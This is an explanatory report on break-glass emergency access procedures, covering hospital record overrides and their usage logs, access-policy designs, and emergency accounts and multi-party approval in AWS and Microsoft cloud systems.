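# Break-glass procedures: letting one person bypass multi-party approval in an emergency

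## What is a break-glass procedure, and which rule does it bypass?

A break-glass procedure is set up in advance to let one person bypass a normal access or approval rule in an emergency, provided that the bypass raises an alarm and someone reviews it afterwards. Hospitals use these procedures for patient records, and companies use them for cloud accounts and production systems, the live computers that serve customers. AI developers face the related question of who may halt an AI system and how many people must agree first.

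Suppose an ambulance brings an unconscious woman to an emergency department. Her allergies and medications are recorded in a health information exchange, a shared database that lets hospitals and clinics see one another's records. She has never consented to this hospital seeing her records, and she cannot consent now. Under the rules in HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access* (2024), a guide for users of an exchange in New York State, the doctor may open her record anyway, but only in a medical emergency. The doctor must also work for an organisation that routinely manages such emergencies.

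The consent rule serves this patient well on every other day, and nobody wants to abolish it because of one emergency. *healthcare fail open vs fail closed* (2013), a blog post on health-care security, describes break-glass as a "fail-open" design, one that allows in an emergency what the normal rules forbid. Most computer systems instead fail closed, refusing access when in doubt. Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman (2020), in *Controlled BTG*, argue that medical systems cannot always do this, since refusing access may block treatment a patient needs. They also warn that failing open has risks, because an intruder who reaches a device connected to a patient can harm that patient.

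### Least privilege and the second approver

The locked record applies the principle of least privilege. NIST, the US standards agency, defines this principle in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, as allowing users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. In the chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues explain that people mistype commands, fall for phishing emails and sometimes mean harm, so a sensible design limits the damage any one person can do.

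Least privilege does not help much with the most powerful actions. Somebody has to be able to delete a customer database or change the access rules, and whoever holds that right can use it badly. Multi-party approval addresses this by requiring two or more authorised people to agree before the action goes ahead. When two people must agree, this is usually called dual authorization or two-person control. The general form is a k-of-n quorum, in which any k of the n people entitled to approve (the holders) must approve the action.

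Requiring more approvals makes theft harder but lets fewer absences block an action. With a 3-of-5 quorum, a thief needs the credentials of three holders, and the absence of any three holders blocks the action. With a 4-of-5 quorum, the thief needs four, but two absences are enough to block. In general, an attacker needs the credentials of k holders to defeat a k-of-n quorum, and n − k + 1 absences block the action.

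A quorum guards against malicious insiders, stolen credentials and individual mistakes. Barrett and colleagues explain that a second approver may catch a mistake before it takes effect. A malicious insider has to show the plan to a colleague and risk discipline. An outsider with one stolen password has to compromise a second person or disguise the request well enough to pass a colleague's inspection.

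Multi-party approval gives less protection than the number of approvers suggests. Barrett and colleagues note that approvers in a large company often use identical, centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who breaks into one can perhaps break into several. An engineer may also find it hard to refuse a manager standing at the desk, and Barrett and colleagues see little value in the arrangement if nobody feels able to say no. NIST suggests rotating the people who share the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization where public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response, which is the situation break-glass procedures are meant for.

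### Where the name comes from

The name comes from fire alarms, which posed much the same problem. Boston opened the first American street-alarm system in 1852. According to Invention & Technology's *False Alarms*, a magazine history, the boxes had heavy locks, and a person or family living nearby looked after each one. A notice on the box said where to find the key. William Channing, one of the two inventors, wanted the boxes to be easy to access in a fire but protected against abuse. Chicago followed in 1864 with 116 locked boxes, and Chicago Public Library's *Calling 911, 1860-1877* records that firefighters, police officers and "certain responsible citizens" carried the keys. According to FFAM's *Early American Fire Alarm Systems*, a fire-service history, the key holder in some towns had to confirm the fire before sending the alarm, which in effect required a second person's approval.

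Locked alarm boxes caused delays, because someone who saw smoke had to find a policeman or ring a stranger's doorbell to get a key, and the stranger might be out. Inventors therefore looked for ways to let anybody send an alarm, but not unnoticed. Some designs were absurd, such as a closet that locked the sender in until a timer released the door and a handcuff that only a fireman could remove, but others were practical. *Fire-alarm signal-box*, Gardiner's patent for a box that needed no key, described a large bell that rang before and after the signal went out, so that people nearby would look round. In 1906 the brothers Loudoun and Frank Campbell patented a version in which a bell sounded after the sender broke a piece of glass and pulled a handle, an idea that schools adopted.

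The glass was meant to break easily, but breaking it was a deliberate and conspicuous act. Later writers on computer security borrowed the term in that sense. Tasali and colleagues also compare the procedure to getting to a fire extinguisher or a hospital's crash cart.

False alarms continued, however. Invention & Technology reports that in the 1970s Boston began removing boxes from areas with many false alarms. Using a street box could attract attention, but the fire department could not tell from the box who had pulled the handle, and that person could be gone by the time the engine arrived. A computer system that identifies its users can show who used the break-glass procedure.

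### Three procedures under one name

People use "break-glass" for at least three different things, and the evidence about one does not carry over neatly to the others.

In hospitals, "break-glass" usually means overriding a denial of access. A doctor has signed in normally, but the access rules don't permit the request, so the doctor declares an emergency and proceeds. NIST calls this an audited override, and its examples of a good reason for one are a threat to human life and an event that endangers an organisation's critical work. The override bypasses a rule about who may see or do what, not a requirement for a second person's approval.

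For cloud accounts, "break-glass" means getting in by another route when the normal sign-in has failed. The administrator may be authorized to enter but unable to prove it because the service that checks identities is down. AWS's *Break glass access*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, covers that failure, a security incident at the identity service, and the loss of the whole team that runs it. The remedy is a highly privileged emergency account that stays unused until one of these happens. (NIST uses different terms. Its "emergency accounts" are short-lived ones that administrators create during a crisis, and it calls the permanent kind "accounts of last resort".) This meaning of "break-glass" is not limited to cloud computing. The Security & Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper on medical systems, applied the term to cases where normal authentication was not working.

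An emergency account may itself require a quorum rather than bypass one. AWS describes a common arrangement in which one trusted person has the password and another has the hardware key, so it typically takes two people to log in.

The remaining use concerns production systems, where an engineer acts alone even though the normal rule requires a second person's approval. Barrett and colleagues describe a break-glass mechanism as one that bypasses the authorization system completely, so it also bypasses any approval requirement that system enforces. Only this procedure bypasses a quorum in the strict sense. Barrett and colleagues also recommend multi-party approval itself as an emergency route, since a colleague's quick approval can replace slower code review without letting anyone act unilaterally.

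The other two procedures are still worth studying. Hospital overrides give ordinary staff a bypass to use under pressure, and the logs can show how often they use it and for what. The logs cannot show what happens when a second person's judgement is removed, because no second person was involved. Emergency accounts offer lessons in how to store a dangerous credential unused for years and how to keep it independent of the system it is meant to restore.

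### The usual sequence of steps

Whatever the setting, a well-designed procedure runs through roughly the same steps.

A break-glass procedure begins when somebody judges that an emergency exists. Ideally, they use conditions that the organisation wrote down beforehand, as NIST asks organisations to do for overrides. Without such conditions, people can treat any inconvenience as an emergency.

The user must then prove their identity. The American Medical Association describes hospital systems that require additional authentication before a user can open a restricted chart. If this step is missing, or if several people share one login, the procedure has the same weakness as a street alarm box, because everyone knows that someone used it but not who. Proving identity is hardest when the identity service itself has failed. Google handles this on its own network by accepting emergency connections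 only from "panic rooms", which are specific locations with extra physical access controls.

The user then states a reason, so that a reviewer has a claim to check as well as a name and a time. Barrett and colleagues prefer a structured reference, such as a ticket or case number, to free text, because software can then check whether the employee opened the record of the customer who raised the case.

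The grant can be too narrow or too wide. Tasali and colleagues observe that clinicians using existing hospital systems often have to repeat the override for each record or device. Their own design opens everything connected to one patient only, for the length of the emergency. An engineer's open session on a production machine is an example of a wide grant, and the log may show that the session began but very little about what the engineer typed. A mechanism that nobody has tried since its installation may not work at all, so Barrett and colleagues want the responsible teams to test it regularly.

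An alarm should go off at the moment of use. Otherwise, the first sign of trouble is a log entry that someone may not read until the next week, and a thief can go undetected until then. Logging can also fail, and designers have to decide in advance what happens when it does. In Tasali and colleagues' design, the clinician still gets in and the session is marked as "uncontrolled", which can lead to a full manual audit later. That seems right when a patient is in danger, but less obviously right for a company's customer database, where a short delay may do less harm than an unrecorded intrusion.

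The sources disagree on time limits. NIST wants emergency accounts to expire automatically after a set period, rather than stay open until an administrator closes them. Tasali and colleagues reject a default time window, arguing that staff in a crisis forget the limit and lose access partway through their work. Both concerns are reasonable, because temporary access may become permanent without a limit, but a rigid limit can cut off someone who still needs it. Letting that person extend the limit would address most of both concerns, though it would add a prompt during the emergency.

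The step that ends an override is easy to overlook. In what Tasali and colleagues call "Fix the Glass", a clinician explicitly ends the emergency and the normal rules return. They found that one earlier hospital design let staff start an override but not end it. Such a system can stay in its emergency state long after the patient has gone home.

The last step is a review after the fact, in which someone judges whether the use was justified. At Google, the team usually does this itself, for example at a weekly meeting to go through the break-glass events of the last on-call shift. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a resource they do not need. A central group looks for outside attackers, whose traces may be spread across several teams. Review can also expose a gap in the ordinary tools if engineers keep breaking the glass for the same routine task. If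 nobody does the review, or if reviewers approve every use without checking it, the earlier steps only produce records. Barrett and colleagues warn that break-glass use can become routine and lose its sense of importance where an organisation's culture does not reinforce careful auditing.

### Prevention exchanged for accountability

An override lets clinicians give life-saving care in situations that nobody foresaw, but Tasali and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves the system open to misuse. The hospital lets the doctor go ahead and judges in a later audit whether the reasons were legitimate. This means the hospital can't prevent misuse, but it can detect it afterwards and hold the doctor accountable.

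How well an alarm and a later review replace prior approval depends on the threat. Review can deter an employee who is tempted to misuse the procedure but wants to keep the job. Scrogin and Bishop, compliance staff at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, warn colleagues that opening a restricted record without adequate reason can lead to dismissal. Review doesn't deter a thief with a stolen password, because the log will record the name of the password's owner. Only the alarm helps against the thief, and only if somebody responds in time to prevent some of the harm. The threat of review may also make people more careful, but it cannot catch a typing error before the command runs, as a colleague might have done. Some harm can't be undone, since a nurse who is dismissed for looking up a neighbour's diagnosis still knows it.

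A break-glass procedure fails if the person using it can tamper with the rules or the records. Tasali and colleagues therefore exclude some permissions from any override, including the right to change the access policies themselves. To protect the records, NIST's rule on separation of duties is that the people who administer access control should not also administer the audit.

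## How does the emergency override in hospital records work, and how often is it used?

Clinicians usually see the override as a warning on the screen. In Portugal, a 2005 law reserves genetic information for professionals whose specialty deals with genetics. At São João Hospital Centre in Porto, the country's second-biggest hospital, the board and the ethics commission decide who those people are. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, describe what happens when anyone else tries to open a genetic report. A window explains the override and the law behind it, and warns of possible consequences. The user can press a button that reads "I don't want to see this report", or give a reason and open it. The window lists two reasons, that the user belongs, or should belong, to the authorised group and that the user needs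 the report urgently, and has a box for typing a different one.

Some systems add further safeguards at this point. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis, lists the usual ones. The user states a reason and retypes the password, so that a passer-by can't use a session that a colleague left open. The override may also open only part of the record or expire after a set time.

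Hospitals also decide who sees the warning. Tasali and colleagues studied the rules of one large US provider, where clinicians don't have to break the glass if they are on the patient's care team, saw the patient in the past 30 days, or will see the patient in the next 30. For VIP patients, everyone else has to repeat the override every seven days. A primary care doctor cannot override the block on records from a federally funded substance-abuse clinic, but an emergency clinician can.

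Once the record opens, the system writes an audit event. HL7 International, which publishes standards for health software, sets out the minimum contents in a draft standard, *TI.2.1.2.8 Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger*. The system must capture the organisation, the computer system, the event that triggered the entry, the date and time, the network address and the reason for access. It must capture the user's identity only "if known", so an entry without a name can still comply. The requirement covers only successful overrides, whereas the Porto system also recorded attempts that users abandoned.

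### What the law requires

The main US law on health privacy is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Tasali and colleagues interpret it to mean that systems should allow access during medical emergencies. Ferreira and colleagues cite HIPAA guidance and documents from Britain's National Health Service as calling for an override. Hospitals largely decide how to provide it and which records to put behind a warning. According to the American Medical Association's guide *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the HIPAA privacy rule requires reasonable steps to ensure that staff see patient information only when they need it to provide care or services. The rule does not require any specific restriction on opening a record, though state law and the federal rules on behavioural health and substance-use records may do so.

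The AMA wrote its guide to correct a common belief that hospitals must put the records of all employees and their families behind the override. The practice is understandable because a nurse who becomes a patient may not want colleagues to read the chart. But the clinicians treating that nurse then have to justify opening the chart repeatedly, and the AMA objects that this takes time from patients. It recommends restricting only the records of employees who ask.

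A second argument for the AMA's position is that every time a clinician breaks the glass for an ordinary reason, reviewers have another entry to distinguish from snooping. But an opt-in rule doesn't protect employees who never hear of the option, or who think of it only after a colleague has looked at their records.

### Writing an override into an access policy

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argued that systems that simply grant or refuse access rarely account for the risk of refusing. In Povey's example, an employee with a deadline arrives early and finds that the printer settings have changed, but can't find the administrator. Employees normally shouldn't edit those settings, but in this case refusing access would make the employee miss the deadline.

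Povey sorts actions into three groups. The rules allow legitimate actions and forbid dangerous ones because of the damage they would cause. Questionable actions exceed the user's normal rights but may be justified, like the repair of the printer. A conventional system refuses both questionable and dangerous actions. An "optimistic" system allows questionable actions, records them and leaves an administrator to judge them afterwards. Optimistic security assumes that most users behave well, that they seldom need questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair any damage. To ensure that damage can be repaired, Povey's system runs a questionable action only if someone has certified a way to reverse it, and it stores the information needed to reverse it in a log that can be added to but not altered.

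Povey thought this approach was too risky for accounting systems because of fraud, but suitable for settings such as health care, where time is short and people work closely together. It only partly suits patient records, because most hospital overrides let people read charts, and an administrator can restore an altered chart but can't undo the fact that someone has read it.

Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, in *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces*, divide the questionable cases more finely. They keep four sets of rules, or "policy spaces", and the system goes through them in a fixed order:

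1. **Normal permissions.** If one applies, the system grants access at once.
2. **Prohibitions.** If one applies, the system refuses, and no emergency changes that.
3. **Planned exceptions.** The system first checks restrictions, which are conditions that a request must meet, and refuses if any relevant one fails. It then looks for an authorisation that fits and, if it finds one, grants access. Either kind of rule can carry an obligation, such as notifying the patient's doctor.
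4. **Unplanned exceptions.** Any request still undecided ends up here. The system grants it, logs it and alerts a supervisor.

In the worked example, a mother brings her four-year-old son, Timothy, to hospital. He has a fractured rib and bruises all over his body. His doctor, Dr Murthy, suspects abuse, and several other people then ask for his record.

| Who asks | Circumstances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
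| Dr Murthy | Treating her own patient | Permitted under the normal rules |
| Dr Wright | Emergency; she is on duty and Dr Murthy is not | Permitted as a planned exception; the system notifies Dr Murthy |
| A police officer | On duty, investigating a crime | Permitted as a planned exception; the system notifies the owner of the data |
| A nurse not assigned to Timothy | Emergency, but the nurse is off duty | Refused, because a restriction fails |
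| A social worker | Helping the child; no rule covers the request | Permitted as an unplanned exception; the system logs it and alerts a supervisor |

The nurse does not appear in the original story, but the sample rules are enough to decide the request. In an emergency, they allow a nurse to read the data of another nurse's patient only while on duty.

The supervisor also uses these reviews to improve the rules. Social workers regularly need records in abuse cases, so the supervisor can write a planned exception that lets them see the records without breaking the glass. If an employee has been selling patient data to an insurer, the supervisor can start dismissal proceedings and add a prohibition. Ardagna and colleagues expect unplanned exceptions to become less frequent as supervisors refine the rules.

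The sample rules also show how a restriction can have unintended effects. One of them lets other hospital staff read a patient's data in an emergency only if the responsible doctor is off duty. If Dr Murthy were on duty but busy with another patient, the system would refuse Dr Wright, while the social worker, whom no rule mentions, would still get access. The system can therefore refuse a request that policy writers foresaw and grant one they didn't, so they need to know in some detail how emergencies unfold.

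*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) adds the override to standard access-control models and the software that enforces them, so that a hospital can specify it precisely. As Tasali and colleagues summarise the design, a policy defines several levels of emergency and attaches permissions to each, so a hospital could give staff less access in a minor emergency than in a major one. Tasali and colleagues object that the design does little to check whether the emergency rules work as intended alongside the hospital's other rules. A conflict between the two sets of rules could block access during an emergency, when nobody has time to find the cause.

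### Limiting what the override discloses

All of these designs decide whether someone gets in. A proposal in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) also limits how much that person then sees. It builds on a system in which patients choose who may read which parts of their records. In an emergency, the clinician signs in, identifies the patient biometrically and sends readings from medical devices, such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, instead of asking for a particular document. The software infers from the readings which emergencies are under way, then looks them up in a fixed table that links each emergency to the kinds of past treatment relevant to it.

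A separate authority checks the request and issues a signed token specifying the clinician, the patient, the permitted categories and an expiry time. The database releases only the matching episodes of care, which the clinician receives as a short "clinical brief". The system ignores the patient's earlier consent choices, so an old refusal cannot block treatment.

Muslim and Grégoire tested the method in simulation on six kinds of emergency. From a synthetic record of 500 items, the software released between 35 for low blood sugar (7%) and 110 for trauma (22%). From 1,000 items, it released between 4.5% and 14.6%. An ordinary override would expose far more. However, the test measured only how much the software withheld, not whether a doctor would have missed something important in the withheld items, and real records may be less neatly labelled. By the framework's definitions, the software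 releases nothing when the readings match none of the listed emergencies, so a clinician with an unusual case would still need another way to open the record.

### How often Norwegian staff used it

Norwegian hospitals have two kinds of override, and the figures are misleading unless they are separated. Hystad describes a general exception for access that is lawful and normal from the user's point of view but was not foreseen when the rules were written. This is called "green light" in software from DIPS, the country's largest supplier of hospital record systems. The other kind, emergency access, is called "blue light" and is for real emergencies only. Green-light users choose from a list of purposes that includes teaching, research and an enquiry from a relative. Blue-light users have to type a reason, and under the health sector's code of conduct, hospitals are to follow up each use as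 a deviation from normal practice.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital record system that made extensive use of exceptions to its access controls. They concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

Hystad reports a one-month count from eight hospitals in Central Norway, probably from the same research. Staff used the general exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record openings, and emergency access 67 times. (Hystad puts emergency access at 0.07% of openings, but on the same total it comes to about 0.02%.) Staff therefore used the general exception about 800 times for each use of emergency access. Most of these overrides happened because the access rules did not match the everyday movement of patients, not because of emergencies the rules had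 failed to cover.

Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), draws that conclusion. Hospital software typically grants access by role and department, while a patient's care is unpredictable and may cross several departments as the diagnosis changes. The thesis therefore recommends access rules that follow the process of care. A survey that Hystad cites supports this account of the problem, as 26.5% of the 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers surveyed said that missing access had prevented them from doing some of their work.

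Frequent use changes how people treat the prompt. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general exception accounted for about 15% of opened documents. Hystad reports that a third of the exception's heaviest users did not consciously choose among the listed reasons. Of 17 frequent users interviewed, about half found it irritating and the others said one gets used to it. Annoyance can also lead hospitals to loosen their normal access rules. Sørlandet Hospital, in southern Norway, gave staff wider access than it had first wanted, partly because they found constant exceptions cumbersome.

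Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse because it was so large and because users had mostly picked a ready-made reason or typed an uninformative one. The one-month count works out to about 1,800 general exceptions a day, so a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 60 hours to review one day's entries. The minority of reasons that were informative were still useful, because they indicated which needs the ordinary rules should cover.

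Software can narrow the search for snooping. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that scored about 7.3 million record look-ups of all kinds against patterns that might indicate snooping. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and clinic managers pursued 29 of those. That is a workable number, although how much snooping the patterns missed is unknown. In the survey of 395 health workers, 17.6% admitted to reading a patient's record without a professional reason at least once. It is impossible to tell from the override logs how many of the 54,096 exceptions were snooping. Auditors of Australia's national system, My Health Record, later faced a similar question.

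### What happened when Porto added a warning

The Porto study compares the periods before and after a hospital introduced an override, whereas the Norwegian logs come from hospitals where it was already routine. Between November 2007 and April 2009, the Porto record system identified genetic reports but did not block anyone from opening them. Staff outside the authorised group opened them 842 times, 84% of all accesses. From May 2009, when the override went live, to the end of 2012, staff outside the group tried to open them 5,608 times. They went ahead in 3,071 cases (55%) and gave up after the warning in 2,537 (45%).

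The warning appeared to prevent nearly half of the unauthorised accesses, but the true effect may have been smaller. The three people who used the override most also gave up very often, and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some users backed out several times before accepting that there was no other way in. Each of those attempts would count as a prevented access, even if the same person opened the report soon afterwards. Of those who gave up, 93% closed the browser and 7% pressed the button provided, which fits with people thinking something had gone wrong.

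The totals are ambiguous too. Completed accesses by outsiders rose from about 47 a month to about 70, but the number of genetic reports grew from 2,875 to 7,774, so accesses per report fell. The warning may well have discouraged people from opening reports out of idle curiosity, but we can't be sure without a comparison group.

Some users may also have given up when they should have continued. Among users who typed their own reason, 52% wrote that they were treating the patient and had asked for the test. One of the three heaviest users wrote "I asked the patient's exam" 124 times over four years, and also gave up 41 times. If this explanation was true, the hospital was making a doctor use the override to read results that the doctor had ordered.

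The ready-made reasons were even less useful to reviewers. Users chose urgency in 40% of overrides and membership of the authorised group in 27%. Of the three heaviest users, one claimed urgency 134 times and another claimed group membership every time. Either that membership claim or the group's list was wrong, and a reviewer could have found out which with one phone call. Ferreira and colleagues could not tell whether anybody was checking the justifications. They also found six overrides with no reason, although the system supposedly required one, and guessed that users had filled the box with spaces.

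### When the override permits an action

An override on a patient record lets someone read it, so misuse would most likely harm the patient's privacy. Tasali and colleagues consider networked medical devices, where an override lets someone operate the device. Their main example is an infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set flow rate. Normally only a nurse or physician assigned to the patient may change the rate. Once a clinician declares an emergency, other users may change it too, including a visiting doctor with temporary credentials. Misuse could then give the patient the wrong dose of a drug that keeps them alive.

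Wrongly refusing access is just as dangerous, and it can happen by accident. Tasali and colleagues ran their own short sample policy through software that checks whether a set of rules does what its authors intend. In the first version, a refusal from any rule outweighed a permission from another, which they had considered the safest choice. The checker found a request that no rule covered. They added rules that refused such requests by default, and the checker then found that the system would stop a nurse from changing the flow rate during a declared emergency. One rule permitted the change, a default refusal elsewhere in the policy blocked it, and the refusal won. They fixed the fault by letting permissions win. Without the checker, the hospital might have discovered the problem at the bedside. (They verified the policy on paper and left building and testing the system to later work.)

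An override on a device also needs a different kind of log. A log of who looked at what, and why, is enough when someone only views data, but when someone takes an action, Tasali and colleagues want enough detail for the system to return to a known safe state after the emergency. If the logging worked throughout, software can do much or all of the checking afterwards and spare the hospital a manual audit. Restoring a safe state is close to Povey's requirement that every questionable action be reversible, and it has a similar limit, since the system can return the pump to its old setting but cannot remove the drug the patient has already received.

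Hospitals also use an override every day on the automated cabinets that dispense medicines on the wards. It lets a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order, so unlike the override on a patient record, it removes a second person's check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, found that many studies reported unnecessarily frequent overrides, often when nothing was urgent. Causes included confusion about which overrides the hospital permitted, too little training and queues at the cabinet. One suggested remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions on time, so that nurses have less need to bypass the pharmacist. Another is to tie each override to a stated medical indication, which would also show administrators why nurses keep using it.

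## How do emergency accounts for cloud systems work?

Emergency accounts are for administrators who can't sign in at all, unlike a nurse overriding a medicine cabinet, who has already signed in. They matter most to companies that rent computers from a cloud provider such as AWS or Microsoft, because their staff can't walk over to the machine and log in at a keyboard.

### The root user

Every new AWS account starts with one identity, the root user, which has full access to the account. AWS advises customers to create a separate administrator for daily work and to keep the root user for the few tasks that require it. These include routine tasks, such as closing a standalone account, and repairing mistakes that have locked everyone out. If the only administrator accidentally revokes their own permissions, the root user can restore them. If someone writes a rule that denies everybody access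 to a store of files, the root user can delete the rule.

According to AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties*, security policies cannot always restrict the root user. A company can group its accounts into an organisation, with one management account at the top and member accounts below it. Policies set at the top can restrict the root users of member accounts, so AWS tells customers to secure the management account's root user first.

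A company with 200 AWS accounts used to have 200 root users to protect. In November 2024, AWS introduced central control of root access. Security teams can now delete the root credentials of member accounts, and new member accounts have none by default, but the management account still has its own root user. To unlock a store of files, an authorised administrator opens a short session from the management account, and AWS limits that session to the one task. This applies least privilege to emergency access, because the administrator never holds the root user's full power.

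### When nobody can sign in

Staff at large companies usually don't have a separate AWS password. They sign in to the company's identity provider, a central service that checks who they are, and AWS relies on the result. This lets the company manage everyone's access in one place, but if the identity provider fails, every administrator can be locked out at once, including those who would repair it.

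AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails*, a guide for companies that run software on groups of servers called clusters, describes four causes of such a failure. The identity provider can go down, a certificate can expire, moving an account can change the identifiers that permissions refer to, or someone can delete the entry that tells AWS to trust the provider. In each case, the failure locks out the people who need access to repair it. A company that hasn't prepared another way in has to open a support case or rebuild the cluster.

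AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* sets out a plan for each of three failures:

| What has failed | Who gets in | How |
|---|---|---|
| The company's identity provider | A small set of administrators | Through an AWS account kept only for emergencies |
| The AWS settings that connect to the provider | Identity administrators, who can repair only those settings | Through the same emergency account |
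| IAM Identity Center, AWS's own sign-in service | Emergency operations staff | Through a direct connection from the company's identity provider |

AWS argues that having a specific process for each kind of failure makes people less tempted to use one general process for everything. It also recommends written steps for confirming an emergency, such as checking that both the main and the standby identity providers are down. In its example, the identity provider is down for four hours while customer traffic surges, and somebody has to raise the limit on the number of servers immediately, although much other administrative work could wait.

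For the first failure, an administrator signs in to the emergency account with a password and a code from a security device, takes on an emergency role, then switches to a matching role in the affected account and makes the change. The company creates all these roles in advance because the AWS functions that create new ones may also be unavailable. Nobody should use the emergency account on a normal day, so any activity that doesn't match an open incident triggers an alert to the security team. Reviewers in Central Norway's hospitals faced about 1,800 overrides a day, but this account is used rarely enough that reviewers can follow up on every unexplained entry.

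The company also has to choose between named and shared credentials. If each emergency administrator has a separate login, the log shows who signed in, but the company has to maintain several long-lived passwords and devices. If they share the emergency account's root user, the company has only one set of credentials to maintain, but it must check its password vault's records to find out who used them. The EKS guide recommends named access. Its emergency role rejects any session without the operator's username, and a second rule stops operators from entering a colleague's. These checks mean operators can use the role only from the command line, which may be awkward for people used to the AWS website.

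AWS's *Emergency failover process* describes a different procedure for the third failure. The identity provider's administrator switches on a direct connection to AWS, and staff ask to join a temporary emergency group, for example by email or Slack. This works only while the company's own identity provider is running, so it doesn't help with the first failure.

AWS wants companies to rehearse these procedures regularly. The EKS guide describes a payment-technology company that tested its emergency route in more than 50 AWS accounts before moving its clusters to a different organisation. In each account, a sign-in with a valid security code had to succeed and one without a code had to fail. The second test is easy to forget, but only it would catch a route that lets everybody in. The company completed the move without a lockout, so the route, though ready, was not used in a real emergency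 during the move.

### Keeping a second person involved

If one person holds the password and another holds the hardware key, emergency access still requires two people. AWS suggests assigning a group of administrators to each credential, so that any member of one group can sign in with any member of the other. It advises a similar split between the root user's email inbox and phone number, since anyone who controlled both could reset the password.

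Unlike an ordinary k-of-n quorum, this arrangement requires one person from each group. With three people in each group, any of nine pairs can open the account, but two password holders cannot. If all three password holders are on the same flight, nobody can get in. A 2-of-6 quorum would still work with any four people absent, but a thief could open the account with any two holders' credentials.

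AWS also offers quorum approval as a service. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* describes two uses, one of which protects the certificates that establish trust between payment systems. The other, which is closer to an emergency account, lets a company reach backups in an isolated vault, for example after an intruder has taken over its main account. Staff request access from a separate recovery account, the approvers receive an email, and AWS opens the backups once enough of them agree. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends managing the approval team in a separate organisation, so that an intruder in the main one can't reach the list of approvers.

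AWS recently addressed two ways a quorum of approvers can fail. An administrator of the sign-in service could defeat the quorum alone by resetting approvers' credentials and voting in their place, so AWS (2026) began requiring approvers to enter a six-digit code from an email within ten minutes. This helps only if the administrator can't read the approvers' email. Approvers can also leave the company or stop responding without anybody noticing. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test votes to find out who is still reachable. AWS warns that its multi-party approval service may not suit operations that have to happen immediately.

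### Microsoft's emergency accounts

Entra, Microsoft's identity service, has no built-in administrator like the AWS root user, so customers must create their own emergency accounts. Microsoft recommends at least two, each with the Global Administrator role. They should exist only in Microsoft's cloud, so that a failure in the customer's own systems cannot disable them.

Some of the lockouts Microsoft has in mind have familiar causes, such as a phone network failure that stops administrators from receiving sign-in codes. Another is caused by multi-party approval itself. A company can keep its administrators' powers switched off until someone approves their use. If the company hasn't named any approvers, Entra's default approvers are the administrators whose powers are currently active. If there are none, nobody can approve a request and the company is locked out. An emergency account avoids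 this deadlock because its role is always active.

Microsoft advises against tying emergency accounts to any individual or to an employee's phone. It recommends keeping the credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations, where several authorised administrators can reach them. However, it also allows individual emergency accounts, which make it easier to hold people accountable and to work remotely.

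Companies should also exempt emergency accounts from Conditional Access policies that could block them. These policies set conditions for signing in, such as using a device the company has approved. A badly written policy could lock out every ordinary administrator, and the emergency account must still work when that happens. Advisers disagree about how complete the exemption should be. *Emergency Accounts*, an article from the security firm NVISO, recommends special policies that accept sign-ins only from the places where the company keeps its security keys. Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, advises against such restrictions. A location rule would hinder a thief, but it could also block the account in an emergency, for example if the office's network address had changed. A company with two accounts could restrict one and exempt the other, though a thief would then have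 reason to target the exempt one.

Every sign-in to an emergency account should alert other administrators. A review then establishes whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and whether the person's actions fitted the purpose. Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes. Brandon Colley, a security consultant writing for Practical 365, calls lack of testing the number-one failure in emergency access. Companies lock the credentials away, then discover during an outage that the account is disabled, expired or misconfigured. Colley gives no figures, but the failure is plausible for an account that nobody normally uses.

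### The second factor becomes compulsory

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, in addition to a password. Earlier advice exempted emergency accounts from MFA because the MFA service itself might have failed. NVISO describes the usual substitute, a long password that a company would split among its executives and its IT and security managers, so that several of them had to come together to use the account.

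Microsoft requires MFA even for emergency accounts, because they pose the same risk as other accounts if an attacker gets in. The requirement began in October 2024 with Microsoft's main administration websites. A year later Microsoft began extending it to command-line tools and other software that can create, change or delete cloud resources, although customers could ask to postpone this extension until July 2026. AWS also phased in an MFA requirement over about a year. It started with the root users of management accounts in May 2024, added standalone accounts that June, and has since extended the rule to all account types (AWS, 2025).

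Some administrators disliked the change. In a comment on Office 365 for IT Pros' *Mandatory MFA Requirement for Access to Azure Sites and Tools* (2024), one reader objected that emergency accounts exist to bypass everything, including MFA, and that a lost or broken key is now an added risk. The objection is fair, but a company can reduce the risk. A hardware key works without an employee's phone or a phone signal. NVISO also recommends registering several keys from different manufacturers in case one product has a flaw.

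Emergency access can still require more than one person after this change. In one arrangement NVISO suggests, the key is kept in a safe, one person knows the combination, and another knows the key's PIN. As with the split password, neither person can sign in alone.

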